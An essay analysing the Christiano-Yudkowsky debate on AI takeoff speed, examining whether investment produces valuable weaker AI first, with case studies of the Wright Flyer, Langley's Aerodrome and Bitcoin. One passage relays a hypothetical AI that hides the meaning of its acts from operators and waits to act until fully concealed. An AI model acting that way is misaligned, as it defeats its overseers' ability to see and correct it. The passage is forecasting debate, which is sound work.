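# The argument that market investment brings valuable AI in weaker versions first

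## The 2018 argument and the conditions it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect AGI disagree about the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to overwhelming ones. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems transform the world before the strongest arrive, whereas in a fast takeoff they have changed it little by the time the decisive system arrives. One well-known argument for a slow takeoff is that anyone able to fund a very powerful AI could have made money earlier by funding a cheaper and weaker one. A valuable precursor (an earlier, weaker or cheaper system that does part of what a later system does) should therefore come first.

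The speed of AI takeoff affects how people should prepare. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a slow takeoff would give governments and laboratories clear warning, and weaker systems on which to test their safety methods. If takeoff were fast, researchers would have to work out those methods in advance, without trial and error.

The disagreement predates the investment argument. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The collected debate, which includes contributions from colleagues, opens with a Hanson essay titled with an investor's question, "Fund UberTool?". According to Alexander, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades. Yudkowsky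 expected AI to take between a few hours and a few years to go from roughly human-like to far beyond human.

In *Takeoff speeds* (February 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff, though Alexander reports that he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published the same month, the research group AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for a sudden jump. It found none of them convincing and called the question open.

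As a test of "slow" progress, Christiano also proposed checking whether world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output now grows by a little under 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. "Slow" therefore refers to the order of these doublings, and the whole transition might still last only a few years.

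Yudkowsky disliked the test. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of his comments on the essay and a conversation that followed, he predicted ordinary economic growth of about 5 per cent a year until a sudden end. He thought law and bureaucracy would keep even quite capable AI from showing up in output figures. For example, a machine that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little when permission to sell it takes years.

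### From a slightly worse machine to an investor's calculation

Christiano argues that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build. The slightly worse AI would bring economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great, so he concludes that the world will already be in upheaval when the incredibly intelligent one arrives.

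Yudkowsky accepted the first step and rejected the second. He argued that a precursor may contain 19 of the 20 insights that a later system needs without having 95 per cent of its ability, and he asked which earlier company had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value. Even when ability grows smoothly, circumstances can make its effects change abruptly. For example, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its acts from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting. An AI able to redesign itself might also pass through the merely useful levels too quickly for anyone to sell it.

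The investment form of the argument answers part of this by giving a reason why somebody would turn a slightly worse system into a valuable one. Christiano introduced it in response to the worry that powerful AI might seem to arrive almost at once, because a machine-learning system can go from very bad to very good over a few days of training. He replied that somebody else could have trained a slightly worse system earlier. If a project can raise $X to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise $X/2 for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world" and collect six months of enormous profits. He also gave a military version, in which a rival could have spent less, sooner, for a fairly large advantage and used it to take the later developer's assets.

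AI Impacts give a similar answer to a related worry, that whoever builds one advanced AI can cheaply run many copies of it. They note that the same is true of a new audio player, but that on each machine it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Because everyone already has one of those older players, people adopt the new one gradually.

By 2021 Christiano was stating the idea as a comparison between value and spending. He would be surprised by a result worth vastly more than its cost in a field where many people were already spending heavily. He would not be surprised if $X of research produced something worth much less than $X, or something worth ten times $X in a case somebody picked because it worked. Yudkowsky saw nothing odd in a "weird powerful prototype" that no one had used for anything before.

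### Four conditions

For the $X/2 argument to work, four things have to be true.

The early funding condition is that somebody must foresee the payoff and pay for the work that leads to it. Christiano thought this condition would hold increasingly well. In the 2021 conversation, he put worldwide research spending at about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and expected trillions before the end of the process. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if annual spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, because the money would then have come too late to fill in the intermediate steps. He similarly explained the sudden strength of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go, by saying that hardly anyone had spent much on Go before.

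The argument also requires the earlier investor's money to produce something. Under the steady returns condition, more money and effort bring progress in many small steps, so half the budget yields a worse machine. If success instead comes in one rare step, half the budget may yield no machine.

The graded value condition holds when a somewhat weaker system is worth a substantial share of the strong one's value. Most of Yudkowsky's objections to the essay concern this condition, including his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away just below a critical point and grows just above it.

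The last condition, release, is that a system that could be sold or used at a profit is in fact sold or used. Yudkowsky doubted this because operators of a powerful but not yet decisive AI might keep it quiet to avoid attention, and regulators might forbid its use. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI timelines, answered the point about regulators in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a second conversation from September 2021. She argued that large gains could come in chip design, manufacturing and logistics, where few rules restrict the use of better tools. Her answer addresses regulation well enough, but not the possibility that a developer prefers to keep the tool to itself.

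### An invented example

In an invented example, a strong AI costs $100 billion and would bring its owner $1 trillion a year. A rival can build a weaker system six months sooner for $50 billion, but the weaker system will earn nothing once the strong one arrives. To recover the $50 billion in that half year, the rival must earn at a rate of at least $100 billion a year. In general, a system that costs C and leads by L years must earn at least C/L a year to recover its cost. The necessary rate in this example would be $200 billion a year with a three-month lead and $50 billion a year with a one-year lead.

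| Value of the weaker system, as a share of the strong one's | Earnings per year | Earnings in six months | Result after the $50 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | $250 billion | gain of $200 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $50 billion | breaks even |
| 2% | $20 billion | $10 billion | loss of $40 billion |
| 0% | nothing | nothing | loss of $50 billion |

A precursor needs only a tenth of the strong system's value to break even, and this low requirement explains much of the argument's appeal. But $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output, so a precursor can repay its investors handsomely without changing the world much. Yudkowsky conceded something close to this when he said that a company might make a lot of money selling a superhuman translator for six months, and that the catastrophe he expects would still follow. On its own, the $X/2 argument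 supports only the claim that precursors will be profitable. For output to double in four years, the precursors must also be worth trillions, and people must be free to use them throughout the economy.

Now suppose that a system has little value or effect below some threshold of performance and a great deal above it. If the weaker system falls below the threshold, it earns nothing, so it loses money even at a reduced cost of $10 billion. Engineers may well build a dozen such systems on the way to the strong one, but no investor builds one for its own earnings, and the first product anyone buys is the strong system.

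AI Impacts uses the example of a gun to argue that crossing a threshold need not cause a jump in usefulness for the money. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets flew just faster than 500 metres a second, while current guns manage 100. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. The speed of guns would jump, but their usefulness for the money would hardly change, because the extra cost would offset most of the gain. The group presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument does not rule out large effects from the jump in speed itself, since even an expensive gun can decide a war if nobody had one like it before. It also relies on two of the other conditions, because manufacturers must know where the threshold lies (early funding) and be able to buy speed with money (steady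 returns). A manufacturer that found a cheap way to pass 500 would keep the gain.

The calculation also fails if the missing piece is an insight that more money would hardly bring sooner. Suppose a small group spending very little has a 2 per cent chance of finding the idea in the next six months, and another $50 billion would raise that chance to 3 per cent. The investor would be paying $50 billion for one percentage point, so the prize would have to be worth $5 trillion to justify the spending. Most investors would stay away. Whoever finds the idea may then have what the investor Peter Thiel calls a secret, something important and knowable that few people know or believe, and may be able to apply it at once with computers that others bought for other purposes.

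Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how often a single insight suddenly makes a leading project's AI work. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works only after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that steadies the training of neural networks. Christiano agreed that individual projects have such moments all the time, but thought the leading ones seldom do because they have already made the easy gains. He also expected the first version of any new idea to appear somewhat before the idea could matter greatly, and its value to grow as people improved it. This weakens the argument for sudden jumps considerably, but only if the first version is poor and improves over years. If an idea worked at full strength on existing hardware from the start, there would be no such period of improvement.

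### What "market efficiency" means here

Participants often describe the dispute as one about market efficiency, a term with two senses. In finance it usually means that prices already reflect what investors know, so nobody can reliably beat the market by reading the news. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this sense when they reason from interest rates to AI timelines. If people expect either great riches or extinction within a few decades, they have less reason to save, so interest rates after inflation should be high. Because rates over 30 to 50 years are low, they conclude that either transformative AI is far off or markets are badly wrong about it.

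Christiano's argument requires a different kind of efficiency, in which no large and visible profit from *building* something stays unclaimed for long. Neither kind guarantees the other. Share prices could reflect everything known about AI even if nobody had noticed a decisive idea. Conversely, one rich backer with an unpopular opinion is enough to get a precursor built, even when the average investor has mispriced the whole sector. Of the four conditions, investors' foresight secures only early funding. It does not make research progress in small steps, or make a machine that is three-quarters complete worth buying.

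In a conversation with Christiano and colleagues on 20 September 2021, Yudkowsky took the behaviour of prices as evidence against Christiano. World markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a heavily indebted Chinese property developer that he had read about several weeks earlier. He said markets had also reacted late to Covid and to the state of American mortgages before the financial crisis. Financial markets have far more participants than AI development and much lower barriers to entry, so if even they react late and abruptly, he saw little reason to expect wise investment to make the effects of AI early and smooth.

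Christiano replied that the market had fallen 1.5 per cent between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5 per cent over the previous two weeks, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky then conceded that a 2 per cent move was close to noise and said he had meant the wider swings around it. Evergrande is therefore weak evidence for his case. Covid and the mortgage crisis are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how late investors are compared with the gap between the precursor and the decisive system. A one-year delay defeats an argument that relies on a six-month lead, but barely affects one in which useful precursors appear five or ten years ahead. Building is also slower than trading, because a trader who spots a falling company can act within minutes, while a developer who spots a missing product needs engineers, chips and time.

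John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who commented on the exchange, suggested a way to make the debate depend less on competing analogies. He treats efficiency as a constraint that, like a rope, may be taut or slack. A taut rope determines where the object at its end can be, while a slack one leaves it free to move. Christiano reasons as though the profit motive were taut, so that any gap worth filling gets filled. Yudkowsky thinks it has plenty of slack, at least where this argument relies on it. A historical case is then informative to the extent that it shows whether a lack of money or a lack of foresight held a precursor back. A product's smooth history proves little if nobody could have made it improve suddenly anyway.

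### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts approached the question by studying discontinuities in other technologies, which are advances well above the past trend. It measures each discontinuity by how many years ahead of that trend it is. For example, if a trend stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, an invention that takes it to 800 has delivered 200 units, or a hundred years of progress, in five years. The discontinuity is therefore 95 years. By this measure, the best chess programs made a jump of slightly more than five years in 2007. In 2018 the group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years in any technology, and it used this low base rate as its starting point for AI.

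The base rate of jumps excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing. The first scooter of a given brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is an infinite but uninteresting jump by that measure. One argument for a sudden takeoff, which AI Impacts calls "starting high", relies on this exclusion. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide, and the first AGI might likewise start at a high level on some measure that matters. AI Impacts replies that any measure that matters is part of a broader one on which people have long been making progress. An AGI that revolutionised the economy as soon as it appeared would cause a jump in the ability to turn resources into profit, and jumps on such broad measures are rare.

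According to a second argument, "one algorithm", intelligence may be conceptually simple, in which case researchers would find it in one or a few huge steps. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing large discontinuities, and that nobody has given a strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions.

Both answers rely on the base rate, which is that innovations are usually modest. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, questioned how much that base rate can support. In a later part of the 2021 discussions (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), he imagined an algorithm, different from current methods and within reach, that could do scientific reasoning at a human level without vast computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, so the base rate may be a reason to bet against it but cannot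 rule it out.

AI Impacts' fuller survey, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020), made jumps look less unusual than the 2018 page had. Of its 38 trends, 20 contain at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. Ten events produced a jump of over a century that stood out clearly from the earlier trend. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these shares are a loose upper limit for technology in general. Even in this selection, a trend had a clear jump of over a century only about once in a thousand years of data. Neither of the two AI trends contains a discontinuity of more than ten years. One covers chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covers image recognition at the arrival of AlexNet, the neural network that won a leading competition in 2012, and has only two years of earlier results for comparison.

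In several of the ten events, a technical record jumped but brought little value, as Katja Grace (2020) describes in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile, but the shells were small and couldn't be aimed at anything more precise than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. These cases fit the idea that value increases more smoothly than technical performance.

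Long-range missiles fit the argument badly. A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its course, and Grace calculates that it can cross the Atlantic only at about 7,000 knots or more. The first one to do so, in 1957, therefore had to be far faster than any aeroplane. Anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have foreseen this, and governments had spent heavily on rocket research, yet the time needed to strike another continent still fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Three of the four conditions held, but weaker versions weren't valuable for this purpose, because a rocket that came down halfway across the Atlantic couldn't strike another continent.

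Another doubt concerns which trends to watch. Alexander relays an exchange about language models, whose skill at predicting text has improved fairly smoothly. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that no one had been able to tell from the prediction score at what level useful abilities would appear. Yudkowsky concluded that smooth trends may underlie events that feel sudden to everyone living through them. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast gradual change in money, jobs or any ability his critics chose, and that they should name one.

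### Humans and chimpanzees

Both sides kept returning to the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans diverged about seven million years ago, a short time for evolution, and share most of their brain biology, yet only humans build reactors and rockets. Alexander notes that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second changed the planet. Christiano replied that natural selection was not optimising for scientific ability. A trait that is not being optimised can improve suddenly when a small change happens to affect it, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness and will make the easy gains early. Alexander compares evolution to a firm that makes excellent products but has forgotten to hire a sales department. Hiring one would make its sales soar, but a firm that cared about profit would not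 go long without one.

Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows. In his view, chimpanzees are of little use for building a reactor because their intelligence is not general, while human brains, which natural selection shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. Relatively few genetic changes produced this difference. He concluded that some small changes to a mind's design bring large gains in ability, whatever the designer is aiming at, and that AI research may run into one. When Christiano and colleagues pursued the matter, Yudkowsky argued that if brain size were the main factor, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before, since a big body can more easily support a big brain. Christiano replied that brains had been growing at an accelerating rate in both primates and birds, so chimpanzees were already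 exceptional and the last step to humans was less special. Cotra asked whether anyone had calculated how fast brains should have grown if size were the main factor, but Yudkowsky had no such calculation to hand.

Christiano's reply does show that human evolution isn't evidence about funding, because evolution had no investors. But it leaves open whether small changes in design can produce large gains in generality, and both steady returns and graded value depend on the answer. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, has since criticised the analogy on different grounds in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. He argues that what each brain learned in its lifetime was lost at death, so progress was bound to leap once culture let one generation build on the last. On his view, the human leap came from this loss of learning, which AI training has never had. Richard Ngo, another AI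 researcher, criticised Christiano's answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* but ended up only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

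## The Wright Flyer and Bitcoin: inventions that cost little

If the investment argument is right, a decisive invention should come from a field where people have already spent heavily and sold weaker versions. Yudkowsky's two main counterexamples are the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin, both made without investors. Orville and Wilbur Wright, who were bicycle makers, built the Flyer and first flew it in 1903. A programmer or small group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto wrote Bitcoin, a digital currency that began running in 2009. How much these cases weaken the argument depends on why richer rivals failed to make them first, and on what the inventions were worth when they appeared.

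### What Langley's money bought

Samuel Langley was an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly*, two of his unmanned steam-powered models flew over the Potomac River in 1896, one for 3,300 feet and the other for 4,200. Linda Hall Library's *Langley’s Aerodrome* records that in 1898 he secured $50,000 from the War Department, along with other funds, to build a version that could carry a pilot. This machine, the Aerodrome, was 52 feet long and weighed 750 pounds with its pilot.

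Much of the work went into the engine. Stephen Balzer, a New York engineer, took the contract in December 1898 but never got more than about 8 horsepower from his design. Langley's assistant Charles Manly rebuilt it and reached 12 to 16 horsepower in 1900, 18 in March 1901 and 52 in March 1903, at a weight of 120 pounds. As Langley put more time and money into the engine, it kept getting better.

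On 7 October 1903 a catapult on a houseboat launched the Aerodrome with Manly aboard, and it plunged into the river. It crashed into the river again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew, and this time Manly nearly drowned. Smithsonian Magazine blames Langley for enlarging his models without allowing for the greater forces on a full-sized aircraft. Langley insisted that the launching gear had caught on the machine, and the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* gives a similar account of the first crash. He had already applied for another $25,000, but the Army refused. Its final report, which *Rebuilding a Reputation* quotes, concluded that "we are still far from the ultimate goal" and that a useful machine would take experts years more work.

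The Wright brothers spent less than $1,000 in total, out of the profits of their bicycle business, while Langley spent about 70 times as much, according to Financial History (2017). The comparison is somewhat unfair to Langley because it leaves out several years of the Wrights' own labour, but the gap is too wide for their labour to explain. Other well-funded attempts failed, as Langley's did. The inventor Hiram Maxim gave up after spending $100,000, and the French government paid for an unsuccessful machine by Clément Ader.

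### What the Wrights knew

In his lecture to engineers, *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) divided the difficulties of flight into three groups: the wings, the engine, and balancing and steering in the air. He thought inventors had partly solved the first two but not the third. Langley and Maxim had put the engine first. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wright and Wright recall their impatience with the expense of mounting delicate machinery on wings that nobody knew how to manage.

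Most designers, including Langley, set the wings in a shallow V so that the aircraft would right itself. The Wrights concluded that such a machine would keep rocking and be of little use in wind. They left the balancing to the pilot, who could twist the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. But in free flight the steeper wing also met more resistance, slowed down and dropped, and the glider unexpectedly turned the wrong way. In 1902 they solved the problem with a movable rudder linked to the twisting of the wings. With a horizontal rudder at the front as well, the pilot could control all three motions of the aircraft: the nose going up or down, the wings tilting, and the nose swinging left or right. Lancaster (2026), in *The Wright Brothers built this plane—and changed the world forever*, calls this three-axis control an essential breakthrough that still underlies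 aviation.

The published science was also wrong. The Wrights' gliders of 1900 and 1901 lifted far less than the standard tables predicted. Authorities disagreed by 50 per cent even about the simplest quantity, the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat surface of one square foot. So the brothers built a wind tunnel and measuring instruments, and recorded the pressure on nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees in steps of 2.5, or roughly 900 readings.

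Some of the Wrights' results looked absurd, such as one in which the wind seemed to put more pressure on a flat square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, contrary to every earlier measurement. If that was true, a weathervane made of two plates at 80 degrees to each other should not stay pointed straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate pushing it further round. The Wrights built the vane, and it swung to one side as predicted.

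The brothers used the same tables to design their propellers, which they treated as wings travelling in a spiral. Wright and Wright report that their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had managed. The brothers had also practised, making nearly 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902, whereas Manly had never flown before the catapult launch.

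The Wrights' engine was mediocre. The mechanic from their bicycle shop built it in six weeks, and it weighed 152 pounds and produced 12 horsepower, or nearly 13 pounds per horsepower. Manly's weighed only 2.3 pounds per horsepower. But engines had already improved a great deal. In his introduction to the 1901 lecture, the engineer Octave Chanute recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1903 an ordinary engine was good enough, so Langley was spending money to perfect a part that was no longer the obstacle. With half his budget, he would have had a heavier engine, and his aircraft would still have lacked proper controls.

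However, the historian Tom Crouch says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* that Langley's models, and his willingness to stake his reputation on human flight, helped persuade the Wrights that it was possible. Langley's spending therefore partly benefited a rival who had paid none of it.

### Thiel's secrets

Chicago Booth's *Peter Thiel on Entrepreneurship* reports that Thiel sorts truths into three kinds: conventions, which everybody accepts; mysteries, which nobody can work out; and secrets, which a person can find out with effort. He thinks people have largely stopped looking for secrets, partly because they assume that, with so many clever people in the world, someone else would already have found anything worth finding. He also thinks that disbelief in secrets leads to faith in efficient markets.

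The Wrights' knowledge fits his description well. By 1900, after a series of failures and deaths, the public grouped people who worked on flight with inventors of perpetual motion machines. Anyone could have discovered that the tables were wrong by building a glider and measuring its lift, but hardly anyone with money was looking into flight.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky called the picture in Christiano's 2018 essay "perfectly anti-Thielian". As he read it, everyone powerful would know the path to AGI and how profitable it was, and would already be investing in every promising part of it. Nobody could then spend $1 billion on computing for the key approach before anybody else had spent $100 million on it. He compared this to a world where Covid vaccine factories were ready on the first day of the pandemic because investors had predicted their value.

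Yudkowsky allowed that AGI might come from an approach that had already made fortunes and was now full of competitors, as in chipmaking. But in the history he knew, somebody usually had to "swerve a bit" from the crowd's direction. On this view, the relevant investment is spending on the approach that turns out to work. In 1903, people spent enormous sums on machines for travel, but almost none of that money went to anything like the Flyer.

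Christiano needs to assume less than the charge implies. His argument can hold even if there are many secrets, as long as no single one is very valuable by itself. His reply was about this condition.

### How little the first aeroplane was worth

In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano answered that somebody had to make the Flyer much better before it mattered. As that happened, aviation became more like an industry, and he thought this was closely related to why so few people had worked on flight before.

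The first Wright Flyer was weak. On 17 December 1903 it made four flights, the shortest lasting 12 seconds and the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds. According to American Heritage, it was hard to control, couldn't turn, and tended to dive into the sand. A gust of wind wrecked it the same day. The brothers needed two more years and two more aircraft before Wilbur flew 24.5 miles in circles over a cow pasture near Dayton in October 1905, landing only because he had run out of fuel.

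The Flyer also had precursors that came fairly close to it, although Yudkowsky remarked that the Wrights' earlier prototypes were not ones that "flew but 80% slower". In 1902 several of their glides covered more than 600 feet, and in the autumn of 1903 the brothers glided for over a minute at a time, longer than any of the powered flights that December. Performance had risen in steps, but commercial value stayed near zero, so no investor would have funded the gliders for their own earnings.

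Sales were slow even after 1905. Lancaster reports that the Wrights first approached the US Army that year, signed a contract in February 1908 and received $30,000 for one aircraft in August 1909, almost six years after the first flight. A French company took orders for about 25 more, and German and British licensees built a few dozen. This supports Christiano's view, since anyone worried about the effects of aircraft had years of warning.

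The support is weaker than it looks, partly because the delay after 1905 had little to do with the quality of the aircraft. Buyers didn't believe the brothers, and a New York newspaper asked whether they were "Fliers or Liars?". The brothers, afraid that rivals would copy their controls, demanded a signed contract before they would show anybody a flight or even a photograph, and they didn't fly at all for more than two years. The release condition failed then, because a useful machine existed and no one was using it.

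The Wrights were also far ahead of their rivals. In October 1906, Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris for flying 197 feet. Wilbur had flown more than 600 times as far a year earlier. When Wilbur flew in public near Le Mans in 1908, the French aviator Léon Delagrange said, "We are beaten." The Flyer had improved gradually, but mostly in a pasture with few witnesses, so European aviators saw the result as a sudden jump. Outsiders might get the same impression if one laboratory developed the weaker versions of an AI system in private.

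### Christiano's two beliefs

In Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, a later part of the 2021 discussions, Christiano set out the two beliefs behind his answer. He believes that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, which he regards as a strong regularity in technology. He also believes, a little less firmly, that larger returns generally draw more people to work on a problem. Either would be enough to prevent a low-cost invention with enormous effects. If the invention needs a great deal of work, two people like the Wright brothers cannot finish it alone. If it needs little work but would bring very large returns, many people will have worked on it and someone will already have made it.

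Bensinger offered a reading of the Wrights' case in which many people may have seen that there were secrets to find in aeronautics but judged them to be of little economic value, like facts about stamp collecting. Yudkowsky similarly summarised Christiano's position as being that the Wrights may have known a secret, but that it had stayed secret only because hardly anybody worked in the field and the first aeroplane was worth so little in itself.

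The Wrights' motives fit this reading only in part. They told Chanute that they were flying for sport and didn't expect to recover their money. But in Kelly's authorised biography, *The Wright Brothers* (1943), Orville says that if they had wanted to make money they would have tried something "in which the chances for success were brighter". He was talking about the odds of success, whereas Christiano's explanation is about the size of the payoff. An investor multiplies the two. If people stayed away because flying machines would earn little, they were acting sensibly, but if it was because they wrongly thought flight was almost impossible, they were missing a secret in Thiel's sense.

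Both seem to have played a part. A single sale for $30,000 would not have repaid Langley's backers even if the Aerodrome had flown, so early flight was a poor investment for anyone with his costs. But it was quite a good one for the Wrights, who knew how to do it cheaply. The $30,000 was more than thirty times what they had spent up to 1903, though they had further costs before the sale.

Yudkowsky accepted that making things often takes a lot of work, but said this wasn't where he and Christiano disagreed. Sometimes the work needs 20 people, or 200, and core research groups often stop getting faster beyond about 50 people. Christiano's conclusion also depends on assuming that the decisive system costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys much of the benefit. Flight is a counterexample to the assumption about money,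 since the successful project cost less than the failures. It still took a lot of work, as the Wrights spent six years getting from their first glider tests in 1900 to a practical aircraft and then several more selling it.

The Wright brothers built a new machine every year from the glider of 1900 to the third Flyer of 1905, so even this cheap invention took a long series of attempts.

### Can an efficient market be surprised?

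In Christiano and colleagues, Bensinger objected to the whole style of argument. He pointed out that even if AI research is a perfectly efficient market, in which people take every profitable opportunity they can see, those people can still be surprised by facts that nobody has discovered, including the fact that some powerful device is easy to build once you know how. He imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would one day allow bombs able to destroy cities. Whether such a bomb needs a nation's resources or one scientist in a basement depends on the physics, and people in 1800 could learn very little about that from the history of boats and buildings.

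Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with this as a first pass but thought history was still evidence. He argued that if newly discovered facts hardly ever have a large immediate effect across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is, and without further information we should expect it to apply to AI too. If one technology in 20 had made a sudden large impact, he would start with a probability of about 5 per cent that AI would do the same, then adjust for the details. He compared this to judging whether a stranger called Alice keeps a fake skeleton at home. It seems unlikely, because most people don't, until you learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween.

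Bensinger thought AI already came with a detail of that kind, because human intelligence has taken over the world once. He compared worrying about the base rate for all technologies to standing in a bookshop and doubting that it has your book because most shops don't sell books. Shah replied that he saw no reason to treat the human brain as a different kind of thing from existing neural networks. He thought most of the disagreement was about whether AGI would involve anything comparable to totally new physics, and guessed that it would not.

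Richard Ngo added that past cases are also evidence of how often people make great leaps of insight. If such leaps are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a route that doesn't need one. Bensinger answered that this doesn't indicate how powerful the resulting AGI will be.

The history of flight partly supports both sides. In 1902, the Wrights' wind-tunnel tables were a good guide to whether the next flying machine would fly, while the record of earlier failures was a poor one, as Bensinger's argument would suggest. But the tables didn't show how soon aircraft would matter, and aircraft became important slowly, as inventions usually do.

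### Bitcoin's precursors

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky thought there was no earlier paper that had all but one of Nakamoto's ideas and led to a currency, a year before Bitcoin, with a tenth as many transactions.

A digital coin is a piece of data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice unless somebody keeps a record of who owns what. The simplest solution is to let a bank or company keep that record, and it is harder to keep the record without one.

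| System | Date | Who keeps the record | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiCash (David Chaum) | company founded 1989 | the issuing bank | about 5,000 customers at its one American bank; bankrupt in 1998 |
| e-gold (Douglas Jackson and Barry Downey) | 1996 | the company, which held gold against the accounts | more than $2 billion of payments a year at its peak in 2006 |
| Hashcash (Adam Back) | 1997 | nobody; it is a computing puzzle that makes junk email costly to send | email filtering |
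| b-money (Wei Dai) | 1998 | all participants, or a group of servers | none; a proposal |
| bit gold (Nick Szabo) | devised 1998, published 2005 | a group of servers that vote | none; a proposal |
| Bitcoin (Satoshi Nakamoto) | paper 2008, running 2009 | any computer that joins the network | see below |

B-money and bit gold already contained most of Bitcoin's ideas. In both, people would create money by solving puzzles like those in Hashcash, and the participants would jointly keep the accounts. Neither solved how strangers could agree on one version of the accounts. Dai called the first form of b-money impractical because it required a broadcast channel that reached everyone at once and no one could jam. Bit gold relied on a vote among servers, so somebody who ran enough of them could outvote the rest.

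Nakamoto solved this by using the puzzles to settle the accounts as well. Computers on the network collect recent payments into a block and race to solve a puzzle based on it. The winner adds the block to the chain of earlier ones and is rewarded with new coins, 50 at first. Each block includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old payment must solve that block's puzzle and every later one again. Participants accept whichever chain took the most computing work, so extra identities are useless without extra computers.

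Arvind Narayanan and Jeremy Clark, in *Bitcoin's Academic Pedigree* (2017), traced nearly all of these components to research of the 1980s and 1990s and credited Nakamoto with the way they fit together. So it is reasonable to say that b-money and bit gold had about 95 per cent of the ideas, but Yudkowsky is right that neither carried any transactions.

A lack of money doesn't explain the gap either. Nakamoto described about a year and a half of programming before the paper appeared, and ordinary home computers ran the early network. Any interested programmer could have afforded to do the same in the ten years between Dai's proposal and Nakamoto's. In Wentworth's terms, the profit motive was slack. One reason may be that the work offered no obvious income, since a currency without an owner has nobody to collect fees like those e-gold charged.

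### Was Bitcoin its own weak version?

The result is different for what customers could do. E-gold had few of Bitcoin's ideas, but it let people send money across the world over the internet, and Bitcoin took years to reach the $2 billion a year that e-gold handled at its peak. At the end of 2010 there were about 5 million bitcoins, worth roughly 30 cents each, or $1.5 million in all, so each would have had to change hands more than 1,300 times a year to match e-gold. At the end of 2012 all bitcoins together were worth about $140 million, and each would still have had to change hands about 14 times a year. By the end of 2013 the price had risen to around $750, and once every four or five years was enough. Bitcoin therefore probably passed e-gold's peak during 2013, its fifth year.

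Yudkowsky answered the e-gold example by arguing that the economy no longer rewards small amounts of cleverness, because regulators block them, and that a version of e-gold 10 per cent better would have been just as illegal. To get past the regulators, he said, "you have to figure out Bitcoin." The history largely supports him. American prosecutors charged e-gold and its directors in 2007, and they pleaded guilty the next year to conspiring to launder money and running an unlicensed payment business. Liberty Reserve, a similar company, handled some 55 million transactions before the authorities closed it in 2013. When a payment system has one operator, the authorities can arrest that operator, and this may still be true of a system that is 95 per cent decentralised.

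This threshold affected how long a system could last more than how much it was worth while it ran. Both companies did a lot of business for years before they faced legal action, so an investor who wanted only a few years of profit could have made it from the weaker technology.

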